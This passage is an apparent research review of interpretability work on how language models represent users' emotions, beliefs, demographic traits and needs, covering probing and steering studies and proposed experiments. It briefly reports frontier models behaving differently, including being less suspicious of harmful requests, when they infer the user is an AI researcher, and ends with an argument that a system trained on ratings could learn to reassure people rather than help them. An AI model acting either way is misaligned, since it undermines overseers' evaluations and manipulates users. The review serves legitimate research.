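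The fear direction is harder to fit into this picture because it was higher for the user's suffering. The researchers built it in the same way, so we might expect it to favour the next speaker too. They interpret the result as the model recognising that the user is in distress. It may instead reflect the next speaker's *concern*. A good reply to someone in a crisis sounds worried, and Claude's "terrified" vector was also most active just before a reply to an apparent overdose. Comparing activations during the user's message with those just before the reply would help to decide between these interpretations.

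### What someone else believes

Beliefs also belong to particular people. A model that follows the woman's story has to represent that she thinks her colleagues wanted her gone, and that she is wrong.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) investigates this with false-belief stories. Each story comes with a statement and two labels, one for whether the statement is true for an "oracle" (a reader who knows everything in the story) and one for whether the protagonist would believe it. The researchers trained a linear probe for each label on the output of every attention head.

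In Mistral-7B, many attention heads accurately encoded the oracle's view. Most heads did no better than the baseline on the protagonist's view, but some encoded both views, so a linear classifier could identify all four combinations of the two labels.

This test needs false-belief stories because when the protagonist's belief is true, the two labels agree, and a probe that detects only the facts will seem to detect the belief as well. If the belief is false in half the stories, such a probe gets 50% of the protagonist's labels right. Heads that do much better must carry some information about the protagonist's view, unless they did well by luck, as a few could among so many. But the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the probes' directions to the activations also changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes weren't trained for, which luck would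 not explain.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to LLaVA-Next-Video, which processes video as well as text. A linear probe could extract the protagonist's beliefs from many heads in this model too.

Later work found that these representations are less stable than the accuracies suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the representation of the oracle's view holds up fairly well when the wording of the prompt changes, but the representation of another person's belief is sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter.

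The woman's false belief is also more complicated than the one in the standard task, because it is about what other people want rather than where an object is. The model has to keep her view separate from both the facts and her colleagues' own view. It may also need to act on the difference, for example by suggesting that she talk to a former colleague. According to the review, models that correctly predict someone's mental state don't always behave in line with the prediction.

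### From one kind of relationship to another

A model may assign emotions to the right people in one kind of relationship and fail in another. A researcher could check this by training a probe on conversations between family members and testing it on conversations between coworkers, romantic partners, or a nurse and a patient. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist.

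The closest existing result comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". This shows that the directions don't depend on those two labels. But the dialogues were still between a human and an AI assistant, with the same words and emotions. The researchers also computed new vectors after the change and compared them with the old ones, which tests their geometry but doesn't show how accurately the old vectors would identify emotions in new conversations.

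The same words can indicate a different state when the relationship between the speakers changes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of two friends who develop a bantering style, so that each automatically takes the other's insults as jokes. Suppose that 80 of 100 insults between strangers express anger, but only 20 of 100 between close friends do. A probe that learned from strangers to treat every insult as anger would classify 80% of the strangers' insults correctly, but only 20% of the friends'. Changing the strangers' names would leave its accuracy on their insults at 80%, because they would still be insulting each other for the same reasons.

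Relationships also affect how much emotion people put into words. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand relationships, rates interactions on a scale from purely social to purely task-oriented. At the social end, best friends spending time together talk spontaneously and show their emotions. At the task-oriented end, people focus on efficiency and expect no relationship beyond the transaction. A frightened employee might tell her best friend that she can't sleep, but tell her manager only that the report will be late. A probe that relied on openly expressed fear would probably miss her fear in the message to her manager.

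Some of the relevant information may be missing from the text. Friends can recognise banter because they remember how they usually talk to each other, but a transcript of one conversation doesn't include that history. If two transcripts are identical but the speaker is angry in only one of them, no probe can classify both correctly without more information about the relationship.

Researchers already have some of the data they would need:

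- *DDRel* (2020) has two-person dialogues with labels for 13 relationships, including siblings, spouses, colleagues, and superiors and subordinates. Its purpose is to test whether a model can identify the relationship, so a study of emotions would need further labels. None of the 13 is specifically a care relationship.
- *Who Are They to Each Other?* (2026) uses recordings of people talking in person. Its familiar pairs include 273 dialogues between friends, 102 between family members, 51 between romantic partners and 15 between coworkers.
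- *RESCUE-BENCH* (2026) covers support conversations with several people. Models have to describe the speaker's internal emotion and identify patterns such as one person pursuing while the other withdraws. These patterns describe how people interact, and the same one can occur between partners or between siblings.

Fifteen coworker dialogues would be too few for a useful test. If a probe classified 70% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 23 percentage points, so a large drop in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

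The topics would also need to match. Families and coworkers often talk about different things, so a probe that failed on workplace messages might have failed because of the topic rather than the relationship. A researcher could instead collect accounts of the same event told to different listeners. The woman might tell her mother, her former manager and her doctor that she has lost her job, and report separately how frightened she was each time. The researcher could then test a probe trained on what people tell their mothers on the other two accounts, and compare it with probes trained on messages to managers and doctors.

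## How do chatbots represent the user?

How a chatbot can best help the woman who lost her job depends on much more than her fear. If she asks about health insurance, a good answer depends on her age and income, how much she already knows about insurance, and whether she wants another job straight away. A chatbot's user model is what its activations encode about the person it is talking to. It can include lasting traits such as gender and education, as well as expertise, goals and current mood.

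The user model can change what the chatbot treats as the user's needs. If it represents her as having little money, the chatbot might helpfully mention subsidised insurance first. But it can also do harm. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked a chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they steered it towards representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

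A list of lasting traits can also leave out what the user needs now. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting a user's habits, background, goals and communication style from a conversation. The prompt is meant to capture stable, general traits, not one-time statements. A chatbot relying on such a list might have a record that the woman likes short answers but not that she lost her job this morning.

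### Reading and changing the user model

Chen and colleagues looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. They lacked real chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with a user from a given group, such as adolescents. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the group from the conversation. Its guess matched the assigned label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it often couldn't determine education.

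The researchers trained one set of linear probes to read the chatbot's model of the user and another to control it. For the reading probes, they made the chatbot begin a reply with "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) and used the activation at the last token. For the control probes, they used the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers the user's question.

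The researchers then steered the chatbot along each probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 had to match two answers produced under opposite settings, such as male and female, to their settings, which random guessing would get right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
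| Accuracy, reading probe | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy, control probe | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, reading probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probe | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but steered better. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for steering it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they learned from activations for many kinds of request rather than a single task.

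The chatbot often refused to state user attributes that the probes could detect. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it declined in 88% of conversations and answered correctly in 10%. For socioeconomic status, it declined in 37%. In one example they examined layer by layer, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, the chatbot's accuracy on gender rose to 86%. A chatbot that refuses to guess a user's gender may therefore still give answers that depend on it.

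### The user or the user's words?

High probe accuracy on role-played conversations may be weak evidence of a user model, because the model that wrote them was told to make the user's attribute show. Accuracy generally increased with depth, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But a probe that only detected words would also do better in later layers, because the activation at the last token contains little about earlier words until attention has brought that information in.

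In the single-author preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier to predict user attributes from counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters in the same conversations, without using a language model. It scored 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. These scores are within 0.02 of the reading probes' scores and higher than all the control probes' scores. Using only the user's messages gave nearly the same results as using the whole conversation.

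The word-count classifier partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by LLaMa2Chat, it scored between 0.76 and 0.90. He concludes that the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), though, probes for impressions of warmth and competence did better than a word-count classifier.

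The steering results are stronger evidence, since a direction that changes the chatbot's answers must affect its computation. But a direction that makes a chatbot recommend dresses may represent words associated with women rather than the user's gender.

Tests on real people are a better guide, and Chen and colleagues ran two small ones. They gave the chatbot five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known, and applied the probes without retraining them. Balanced accuracy, which weights men and women equally, was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe, compared with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.91 on the synthetic chats. The reading probe therefore transferred fairly well, but the test covered only gender and used comments rather than chats. Neither paper reports how well a word classifier like Garg's would do on these comments, where phrases like "my husband"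 could strongly suggest the writer's gender. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic information about real people from their essays, but it examined the model's answers, not its activations.

For the other test, the researchers built a dashboard that displays the user model during a chat and lets the user change it. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age group, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had a college education, at least 17 were aged 18 to 64, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right at least 82% of the time, so the 78% is not evidence that the probes could tell these users apart.

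The study is more useful as evidence of how the chatbot treated people. One man's dashboard wrongly displayed "female", but this was consistent with the chatbot suggesting dresses to him. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. When another set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days.

### Learning a user vector from the model's own answers

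The man with the dresses shows why we need to distinguish who the user is from who the model treats the user as. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) study only who the model treats the user as. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation and treat its answers as its beliefs. The label for income, for example, is the income level the model picks, whatever the user earns. The 13 attributes include gender, education and income, as well as how complex the user's reasoning is, whether the user means harm, and how the user feels.

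The method compresses these beliefs into a user vector of 128 numbers. It uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" that receives the conversation and a "student" that receives only a question about the user. A matrix A turns the teacher's activation at the last token, h_T, into the user vector v:

v = A h_T

A second matrix, B, converts v back into a full-sized activation, which the researchers add to the student's activation, h_S:

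new h_S = h_S + B v

They then adjust A and B until the student's answers match those the model gives when it has both the conversation and the question. The model's own weights stay fixed. The student never receives the conversation, so any information it uses about the user has to come through v.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

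mismatch = Σ b_k log(b_k / s_k)

Here b_k is the model's probability for option k when it has the conversation, and s_k is the student's. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income, while the student assigns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The mismatch is 0.6 log 3 + 0.3 log 0.5 + 0.1 log 0.5, or about 0.38 with natural logarithms.

The researchers trained and tested on about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which supply the hostile users that are rare in ordinary chats. To compare the user vector with the raw activation, they trained linear probes on each to recover the model's beliefs. They also tried steering with each by adding a difference of means, such as the average for "female" minus the average for "male", and measured how often the model's answers about the user flipped.

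| Model | Probe F1, user vector | Probe F1, raw activation | Answers flipped, user vector | Answers flipped, raw activation | Answers flipped, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector has 1/32 as many numbers as the raw activation but keeps almost all the information a linear probe can use. Its advantage in steering is large, but the comparison favours it because the researchers trained A and B to change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then scored steering on questions of the same kind. Steering was also not very selective. In Llama, beliefs about the 12 untargeted attributes flipped 37% of the time.

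A test on refusals gives better evidence that the user vector matters outside those questions. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. Changing the inferred intent from adversarial to benign lowered this to 62% for the same requests. Changing the inferred gender or adding a random direction lowered it to 87%, so roughly a third of the drop to 62% could come from any disturbance to the activations.

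### Stated traits and natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer from stated traits to natural conversations. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of unrelated tasks and trained probes on the raw activations. These probes reached an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on other tasks that began with such sentences, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would give about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better, with an F1 of 0.58 to 0.72 on the stated traits.

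A probe could have reached the near-perfect scores just by recognising specific sentences, because each trait had only four fixed phrasings and the test held out tasks rather than phrasings. The meaning of the labels also changed between the two sets, from what the sentence stated to what the model inferred, so some of the drop may come from the labels rather than from a different internal representation. Still, a developer who had tested a probe only on stated traits would have badly overestimated how well it worked on ordinary chats.

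The labels are the model's own beliefs about users, so a good score on natural conversations doesn't show that those beliefs are correct. If a model assumed that every user who asked about knitting was a woman, a probe that reproduced this mistake would score perfectly. The study also found that much of the user vector is the same for everyone. The researchers decoded the average vector and got a male, European, middle-income user who is apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, although the models were confident only about the good intentions. A similar default in LLaMa2Chat might explain why the dashboard was right about men more often than about women (70% against 59%, averaged over all turns).

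### Clear clusters that didn't reflect people's tastes

A user representation can look well organised without containing what its labels suggest. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) examines a film recommender, which is not a chatbot but also represents users from text. One language model writes a profile of each user from their reviews. A second model, which the researchers fine-tuned for the task, receives the profile and predicts how the user would rate a given film.

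On a two-dimensional map of the recommender's activations, the profiles formed well-separated groups that reflected how the profiles were worded rather than the users' taste in films. The researchers labelled 1,500 users by the genre that dominated their reviews: 795 romance, 530 crime and 175 action. The groups matched these labels no better than chance, and each contained roughly the same mix of tastes. A linear probe for taste had an accuracy of 0.449, compared with 0.406 for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 0.530 for always guessing romance.

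Steering also looked more successful than it was. Adding the difference between the averages for crime and romance raised the probe's probability that a user preferred crime from 6% to 100%. But crime films' predicted ratings fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984 out of 5, and their average rank among 330 films barely changed. The change in the probe's output was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had added the same difference that the probe detects.

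Mamie and van den Bergh trace the failure to the recommender's training data, which contained only films that people had chosen to watch and review. The recommender could predict these ratings well from how generous each user was and how good each film was, with little need to learn which users like which films. A chatbot learns from much more varied text, so it may well represent tastes better. But researchers would also need to compare clusters in its activations with facts about the users that don't come from the text the model was given.

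### Inferring a stereotype and tracking an individual

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether such probes detect attributes of users or only of their words. For the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status classified the user as wealthy. That is reasonable, but a probe that associates "Rolls-Royce" with wealth would classify a user who wrote "I wash my boss's Rolls-Royce" the same way.

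A chatbot stereotypes a user when it infers the user's group from a cue and then assumes the user is like a typical member of that group. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested for this in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write matched pairs of conversations, one with cues such as foods, hobbies or cultural references associated with a group, and the other with neutral wording. Neither stated the user's identity. Each model then recommended five films. Cues for a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for a White user had no significant effect in any.

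The more a cue changed the activations at certain layers, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. A stronger cue could affect both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the activations changed the recommendations. But Yan and colleagues report that removing the direction associated with a cue could suppress its effect, often more successfully than telling the model to ignore demographics.

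These results can show only that models use group associations, because there was no real user whose tastes the recommendations could match. Tracking an individual may also start with a group association, but what the user reveals about herself then has to override it. Suppose the woman sells yachts for a living and mentions them to the chatbot. If four out of five people who write about yachts are well off, the odds are 4 to 1 that she is too. She then writes that she can't pay next month's rent. If people short of money are 20 times as likely to write this, the odds become 4 to 20, or 1 to 5. A model that tracks her should encode a low income from then on, even if she mentions yachts again.

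An ordinary accuracy score can hide a probe's reliance on stereotypes. For example, a probe that labels everyone who writes about yachts "well off" would be right for four out of five of them. A test therefore needs real users who report their own attributes, with separate scores for those who don't fit the stereotype.

Garg suggests using data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute. That would remove the shortcut, but if nothing in the text indicates a user's income, the model has no basis for representing it. Pairs of messages with nearly the same words, like those used to test emotion probes, would work better. A probe should indicate a low income for "I can't pay my rent" but not for "My tenant can't pay his rent", and should still get both right several messages later.

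### Recognising a person and keeping up with changes

Some models can recognise particular people. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) reports that frontier models may behave differently when they infer that the user is a specific AI researcher. For example, they can report less confidence about their own behaviour or be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The clue can be an email address or even the user's writing style. This is individual inference, but it draws on what the model learned about that person in training, so it wouldn't help with the woman who lost her job unless the model had learned about her too.

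For most users, a chatbot has to build its user model during the conversation and revise it when something changes. Three participants in the dashboard study noticed that the user model changed frequently and lost information they had given at the start. Holmov and colleagues leave changes over long conversations to future work. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder to extract a model's representation of the user from its activations. They say the decoder works better than asking the model directly and transfers to new contexts. According to Holmov and colleagues, the dataset was synthetic, so the decoder would need a separate test with real users.

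To test whether a chatbot updates its representation of the user, a researcher could have a user mention early in a chat that she is unemployed, and ten messages later that she starts a new job on Monday. The output of a probe for employment should change after she mentions the job and stay changed while she asks about something else. It should not change if she writes instead that her *sister* starts a new job on Monday.

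## Do models represent needs as distinct from feelings?

A chatbot can represent that a user is angry without representing what would help. Suppose Mara and Jonas are equally angry, and each sends a colleague the message "Not now. Leave me alone." Mara hasn't eaten all day. Jonas has just found out that his team went to lunch without him for the third time this week. Mara needs food and Jonas needs to be included, but an anger probe would give both messages the same score.

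Neither message mentions food, so nothing in the text distinguishes the two needs. Mara may also be wrong about her own need. If asked what was wrong, she might blame the meetings, and a label based on her answer would be "needs a lighter schedule".

Needs are also further removed from the text than feelings. *Reflections on Sentiment/Opinion Analysis* (Li and Hovy, 2015) describes a chain in which a need leads to a goal, the goal to a plan, and the plan to particular actions and objects. People often write only about the actions and objects. A review that says a detergent "removes stubborn stains" has no obvious sentiment words, but we can tell that the customer is satisfied because we know why people buy detergent. The same object can serve different needs. In a bread shop, a beggar may care only about the price and a billionaire only about the quality.

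### Lists of needs

Researchers who want a classifier to predict needs must first choose a list of them, usually from psychology. Abraham Maslow's 1943 hierarchy has five levels: physiological needs such as food and sleep, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). Maslow proposed that people turn to the higher levels once they have met the lower ones. Steven Reiss's list of basic motives is more detailed and includes family, status, curiosity and vengeance. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory has three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people).

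These lists are theories about people, and there are reasons not to treat their categories as facts. They divide needs differently, and even Reiss's list has 19 entries in one dataset and 16 in another. Li and Hovy point out that some actions, such as soldiers setting out to arrest an enemy leader, fit no level of Maslow's hierarchy, while others, such as going to college, serve several needs at once. Reiss's list also covers motives, which are not the same as needs. Jonas may want revenge on his team without needing it for his well-being, and Mara needs food even if she isn't thinking about eating.

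The order of the levels is a further assumption. *PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) had six language models play an immigration inspector. The applicants' stories expressed a need for existence (such as food or safety), relatedness or growth, three categories from a theory that builds on Maslow's. One model rejected everyone. Four of the other five approved applicants with relatedness needs least often, although the theory puts relatedness before growth. The paper treats such departures as a possible sign that a model is less aligned with people. But the theory is about which of their own needs people meet first, so it doesn't settle whose needs an inspector should put first.

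### Labelling the motives in a story

*Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) introduced the founding dataset for this work. The dataset labels each character at each line of 15,000 short stories about everyday events.

Crowd workers first identified the characters and the lines that mention them. Four workers then judged whether a character was acting intentionally in a line. If at least two thought so, three other workers explained the character's motive in their own words and chose matching categories from Maslow's five and Reiss's 19. In one story about the narrator's cousin, a worker wrote that the narrator had acted "to have company", and chose love from Maslow's categories and family from Reiss's.

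Workers annotated emotions in a parallel process, describing how a character would feel after a line and rating eight basic emotions, even for characters the line doesn't mention. Because category labels were expensive, only a third of the stories have them, and the rest have only the free descriptions.

The table shows how well annotators agreed and how well models predicted the labels. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), and the other columns are F1 scores out of 100.

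| Labels | Annotator agreement | Random guessing | Best model, from the story | Simple word model, from the workers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow's 5 needs | 0.30 | 13 | 35 | 65 |
| Reiss's 19 motives | 0.24 | 3 | 25 | 49 |
| 8 emotions | 0.32 | 17 | 30 | 53 |

Raw agreement between annotators is much higher than the alphas, at 77% for Maslow and 91% for Reiss, because most categories don't apply to most lines and two people will usually agree that a given category is absent. The alphas imply that chance alone would produce roughly 67% agreement for Maslow and 88% for Reiss. Rashkin and colleagues add that many disagreements were between similar motives, such as serenity and rest, which makes the low alphas less worrying.

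On these figures, Maslow's needs were no harder than emotions for either annotators or models. The reasons for expecting needs to be harder may still hold, because the procedure left out many of the difficult cases. Annotators were asked about motives only when a character did something on purpose. A character who trips, or who is hungry and does nothing about it, should get no motive label. The dataset therefore covers only needs that people act on, and would miss Mara's.

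The last column shows that working out a character's motive is harder than matching it to a Maslow category. A model that only weighted individual words could pick the category fairly well from a worker's written explanation of why the character acted. Much more complicated networks did about half as well from the story itself.

Context helped models distinguish between characters' emotions. In a story about a cancelled flight, a model that received only the current line predicted the same emotions for the passenger, his wife and the pilot. With the earlier lines about each character, it correctly predicted sadness for the couple and no reaction from the pilot. The top models did best on physiological needs, especially food, perhaps because these involve a small set of concrete actions such as cooking. That could also make food an easy category for a model that relies on telltale words.

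### Chains of commonsense knowledge

If stories leave out the link between an event and a need, a model might get it from another source. Paul and Frank (2019), in *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs*, took such links from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts that connects concepts through relations such as "causes" or "is a".

Their system looks up the words of a sentence and the one before it in ConceptNet, and finds the shortest paths from those words to each need. It scores each concept on a path by how central it is to the part of ConceptNet around the sentence, averages the scores, and keeps the three highest-scoring paths for each need. A neural network combines these paths with the text. In one story, a man queues for hours to renew his driving licence and drives home "after an exhausting day". Without the paths, the neural network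 predicted status, approval and order. With them, it used a path from "exhausting" through "fatigue" to "rest", and correctly predicted rest.

The table gives F1 scores with two kinds of word vectors. GloVe has one fixed vector for each word, while ELMo adjusts the vector to the context.

| Word vectors | Maslow, without paths | Maslow, with paths | Reiss, without paths | Reiss, with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
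| GloVe | 53.5 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| ELMo | 59.8 | 61.7 | 35.4 | 36.7 |

The paths improved predictions in every case, but less with ELMo, which may already supply some of the same knowledge. Randomly chosen paths did not help, so the improvement wasn't just due to a larger network. But three experts who checked 50 cases found a relevant path in only 34% of them. The system's explanation of a need is therefore often wrong or missing, even when its prediction is right.

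Without using any paths, Paul and Frank's network beat the earlier models on Maslow by 21 points, but part of that gain may come from a change in the test. In the earlier study, random guesses had a precision of 7.5%, so at least 63% of the tested cases had no Maslow label. Paul and Frank describe their cases as sentences with need labels. If every case has at least one of the five labels, random guessing would score at least 29 instead of 13.

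Jonas's need, which Reiss calls "belonging", had the least training data. The category had 24 training examples, and the network's F1 for it was 4.7 without the paths and 7.1 with them. Paul and Frank dropped it from their later experiments. They also found some disputable labels. For "Tom lost his job", the annotators had chosen order, while the network predicted savings, which Paul and Frank considered correct. Neither label covers the companionship Tom may have had at work.

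### Asking language models about motives

Language models can answer questions about motives without training on motive labels. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 200 scenarios based on invented characters, Amazon reviews and blog posts. For each scenario, the models answered three multiple-choice questions, choosing a person's motive given what they did, their likely behaviour given their motive, or both. Each question had six options, so random guessing would get about 17% right.

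GPT-4o scored highest, at 80.9%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 57%, and those with more than 34 billion averaged 71%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered most of their scores, including GPT-4o's, which fell to 76.3%. The researchers suggest that reasoning led models to pick the most logical motive, whereas people choose the one that best fits the situation.

| Need | GPT-4o | Average of ten models |
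|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 86% | 79% |
| Safety | 83% | 77% |
| Love and belonging | 77% | 68% |
| Esteem | 80% | 70% |
| Self-actualisation | 83% | 77% |

Love and belonging was the weakest category for seven of the ten models, and esteem was the weakest for the other three. Yong and colleagues think text expresses needs for love and belonging less explicitly, which fits the argument that unmentioned needs are harder to learn. But all the models answered the same questions, so the questions about love and belonging may have been harder for other reasons.

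The correct answers are also judgements about imaginary people. In one question, a country musician who has been visiting barbecue restaurants could write a song about them to deepen her connection with the community, or organise a concert to raise funds for local causes. GPT-4o chose the concert and was marked wrong. Most people may expect the song, but the musician has no actual motive to check the answer against. When five people answered each question, they agreed with the intended answer 93% of the time, so GPT-4o trails people by less than it trails a perfect score.

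The version of GPT-4o in this test dates from May 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current models. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but instead measured whether their advice supported or frustrated the autonomy, competence and relatedness of seven simulated help-seekers. Another language model rated the advice using a questionnaire based on self-determination theory. DeepSeek scored best on autonomy and relatedness, and Claude on competence. A reply can support a need without the model having identified it, since polite encouragement suits most people.

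### Comparing answers with what people say they need

Zhu, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say*, asked 24 people to write a comment about a product they had bought or planned to buy. The writers then stated their goals and rated from 1 to 5 how closely these related to each of 13 psychological needs, such as autonomy, comfort, security and relatedness. For each comment, five designers and two language models tried to infer the goals and ratings from the text alone.

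One writer liked a portable charger because it was small and lasted a long time. The writer's deeper goal was to stay connected and feel safe knowing they could contact someone. GPT-4 inferred a wish to be "always connected and reachable", which is close but leaves out safety. Across the 24 comments, GPT-4 did as well as the designers at rating needs, while GPT-3.5 did worse. Again, prompting the models to reason in steps brought no overall improvement.

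Matching the designers may not mean much, because the measure of success is lenient. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computed the cosine similarity between the inferred ratings and the writer's own. If a writer gave six needs the highest rating and seven the lowest, someone who ignored the comment and gave every need the same middle rating would still get a similarity of √(6/13), or about 0.68. The study compares the models with designers but not with a uniform guess.

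Inferences from longer comments were no more accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that much of the relevant information came from the prior knowledge of designers and models. If so, both may have inferred what people typically want from a charger, much as a chatbot may infer a user's tastes from a stereotype. Such inferences would be right for most buyers, but not for someone who wanted the charger for an unusual reason.

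The researchers also acknowledge that their standard would count it as an error when an observer correctly identifies a need the writer isn't aware of. For example, a model that worked out that Mara was hungry would lose points for disagreeing with her.

### What no one seems to have probed

All these studies test answers or labels, so they can't show how a model represents a need internally. A model might infer Jonas's need only when asked about it, using a general rule that people dislike being left out. Its activations might then never represent his need while it processes an ordinary message.

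Sofroniew and colleagues expect language models to have learned representations of hunger, fatigue, physical discomfort and disorientation, and say that the method they used to extract representations of emotions could work for other concepts too. They chose emotions because AI assistants often express enthusiasm or concern, but rarely express hunger outside role-play. That is a good reason if the aim is to explain how an assistant behaves, but it doesn't apply to users, who are often hungry or tired.

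A search of preprints since 2025 found no probe of a need. One may still exist, especially for loneliness, safety or belonging, which the search did not cover by name. The nearest results concern pain, like the directions described earlier. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a linear probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly, but the researchers had added both states to the model's activations, so the model didn't have to infer either from a text.

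Even a good hunger probe would not show that a model represents the need for food, because a person can need food without feeling hungry, as when a fever takes away their appetite. We lack evidence that activations encode what a person needs separately from how they feel, and that they do so when the person doesn't mention the need.

### An experiment that would separate needs from feelings

A researcher could look for this by writing texts that combine every need with every emotion. Some people in the texts would be angry from hunger and others sad from hunger, and likewise for exclusion, danger and lack of sleep. If m(n, e) is the average activation for texts with need n and emotion e, the vector for a need would be

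v_n = average of m(n, e) over all emotions − average of m(n, e) over all needs and emotions

Suppose the first entry of the activation is 1 for hunger and −1 for exclusion, and the second is 1 for anger and −1 for sadness. If the texts include all four combinations, the averages for hunger are (1, 1) with anger and (1, −1) with sadness, so v_hunger is (1, 0), which has no emotion component. If the texts included only angry hungry people and sad excluded ones, v_hunger would be (1, 1), and a sad hungry person and an angry excluded person would both score 0.

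A first test could use the stories from Rashkin and colleagues, some of which have labels for both motives and emotions. A researcher could train a probe for needs on characters who are angry or sad and test it on characters who are afraid or content. The small number of examples for belonging would be a problem, and testing needs that nobody acts on would require new texts.

The probe would also have to do better than a method that only averages word meanings. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of fixed word vectors were enough to identify emotions in texts on new topics. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about a point. Needs may be even easier to identify this way, because texts about hunger mention kitchens and texts about exclusion mention parties.

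Pairs of texts that use nearly the same words would help to rule this out. For example, "I skipped lunch and the canteen is closed, not open" describes a need that will go unmet for a while, but "I skipped lunch and the canteen is open, not closed" describes one that is easy to meet. The two sentences have the same average word vector. Other pairs could swap who has eaten and who hasn't, which would change whether the need exists.

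The hardest cases to label are needs that people don't notice. For food and sleep, researchers could collect participants' messages along with records of when they last ate and how long they slept, so that the labels don't depend on what participants believed. Belonging has no equally independent measure, but researchers could offer some participants company and others something irrelevant, and see which of them felt better. If a model represents needs separately from feelings, adding the vector for hunger to the activations for an angry message should make the model more likely to suggest a meal, without making its reply more soothing.

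### Do needs depend on a person's own picture of the world?

The idea that a model could learn what people need assumes that there is something definite to learn. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) raises a difficulty for the related case of what people *value*. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is happy. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and an AI system has a different model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to them. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, and it is unclear what a system should do about that if there are no ghosts.

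People want the world to be a certain way, not just to believe that it is. Suppose Jonas values being liked by his team at 10 and not being liked at 0. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that they like him, his expected value is 5. A chatbot that convinces him the chance is 90% raises his expected value to 9 without changing his team's opinion of him. A system that learned from his ratings could therefore learn to reassure him instead of helping him.

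Wentworth gives the example of an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If the person notices a genocide only when it appears in the news, the system may learn that they prefer genocides that go unreported. Asking them to rank the system's actions instead would not solve this, because they can't foresee all the consequences. Watching what they do would not solve it either, because people also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

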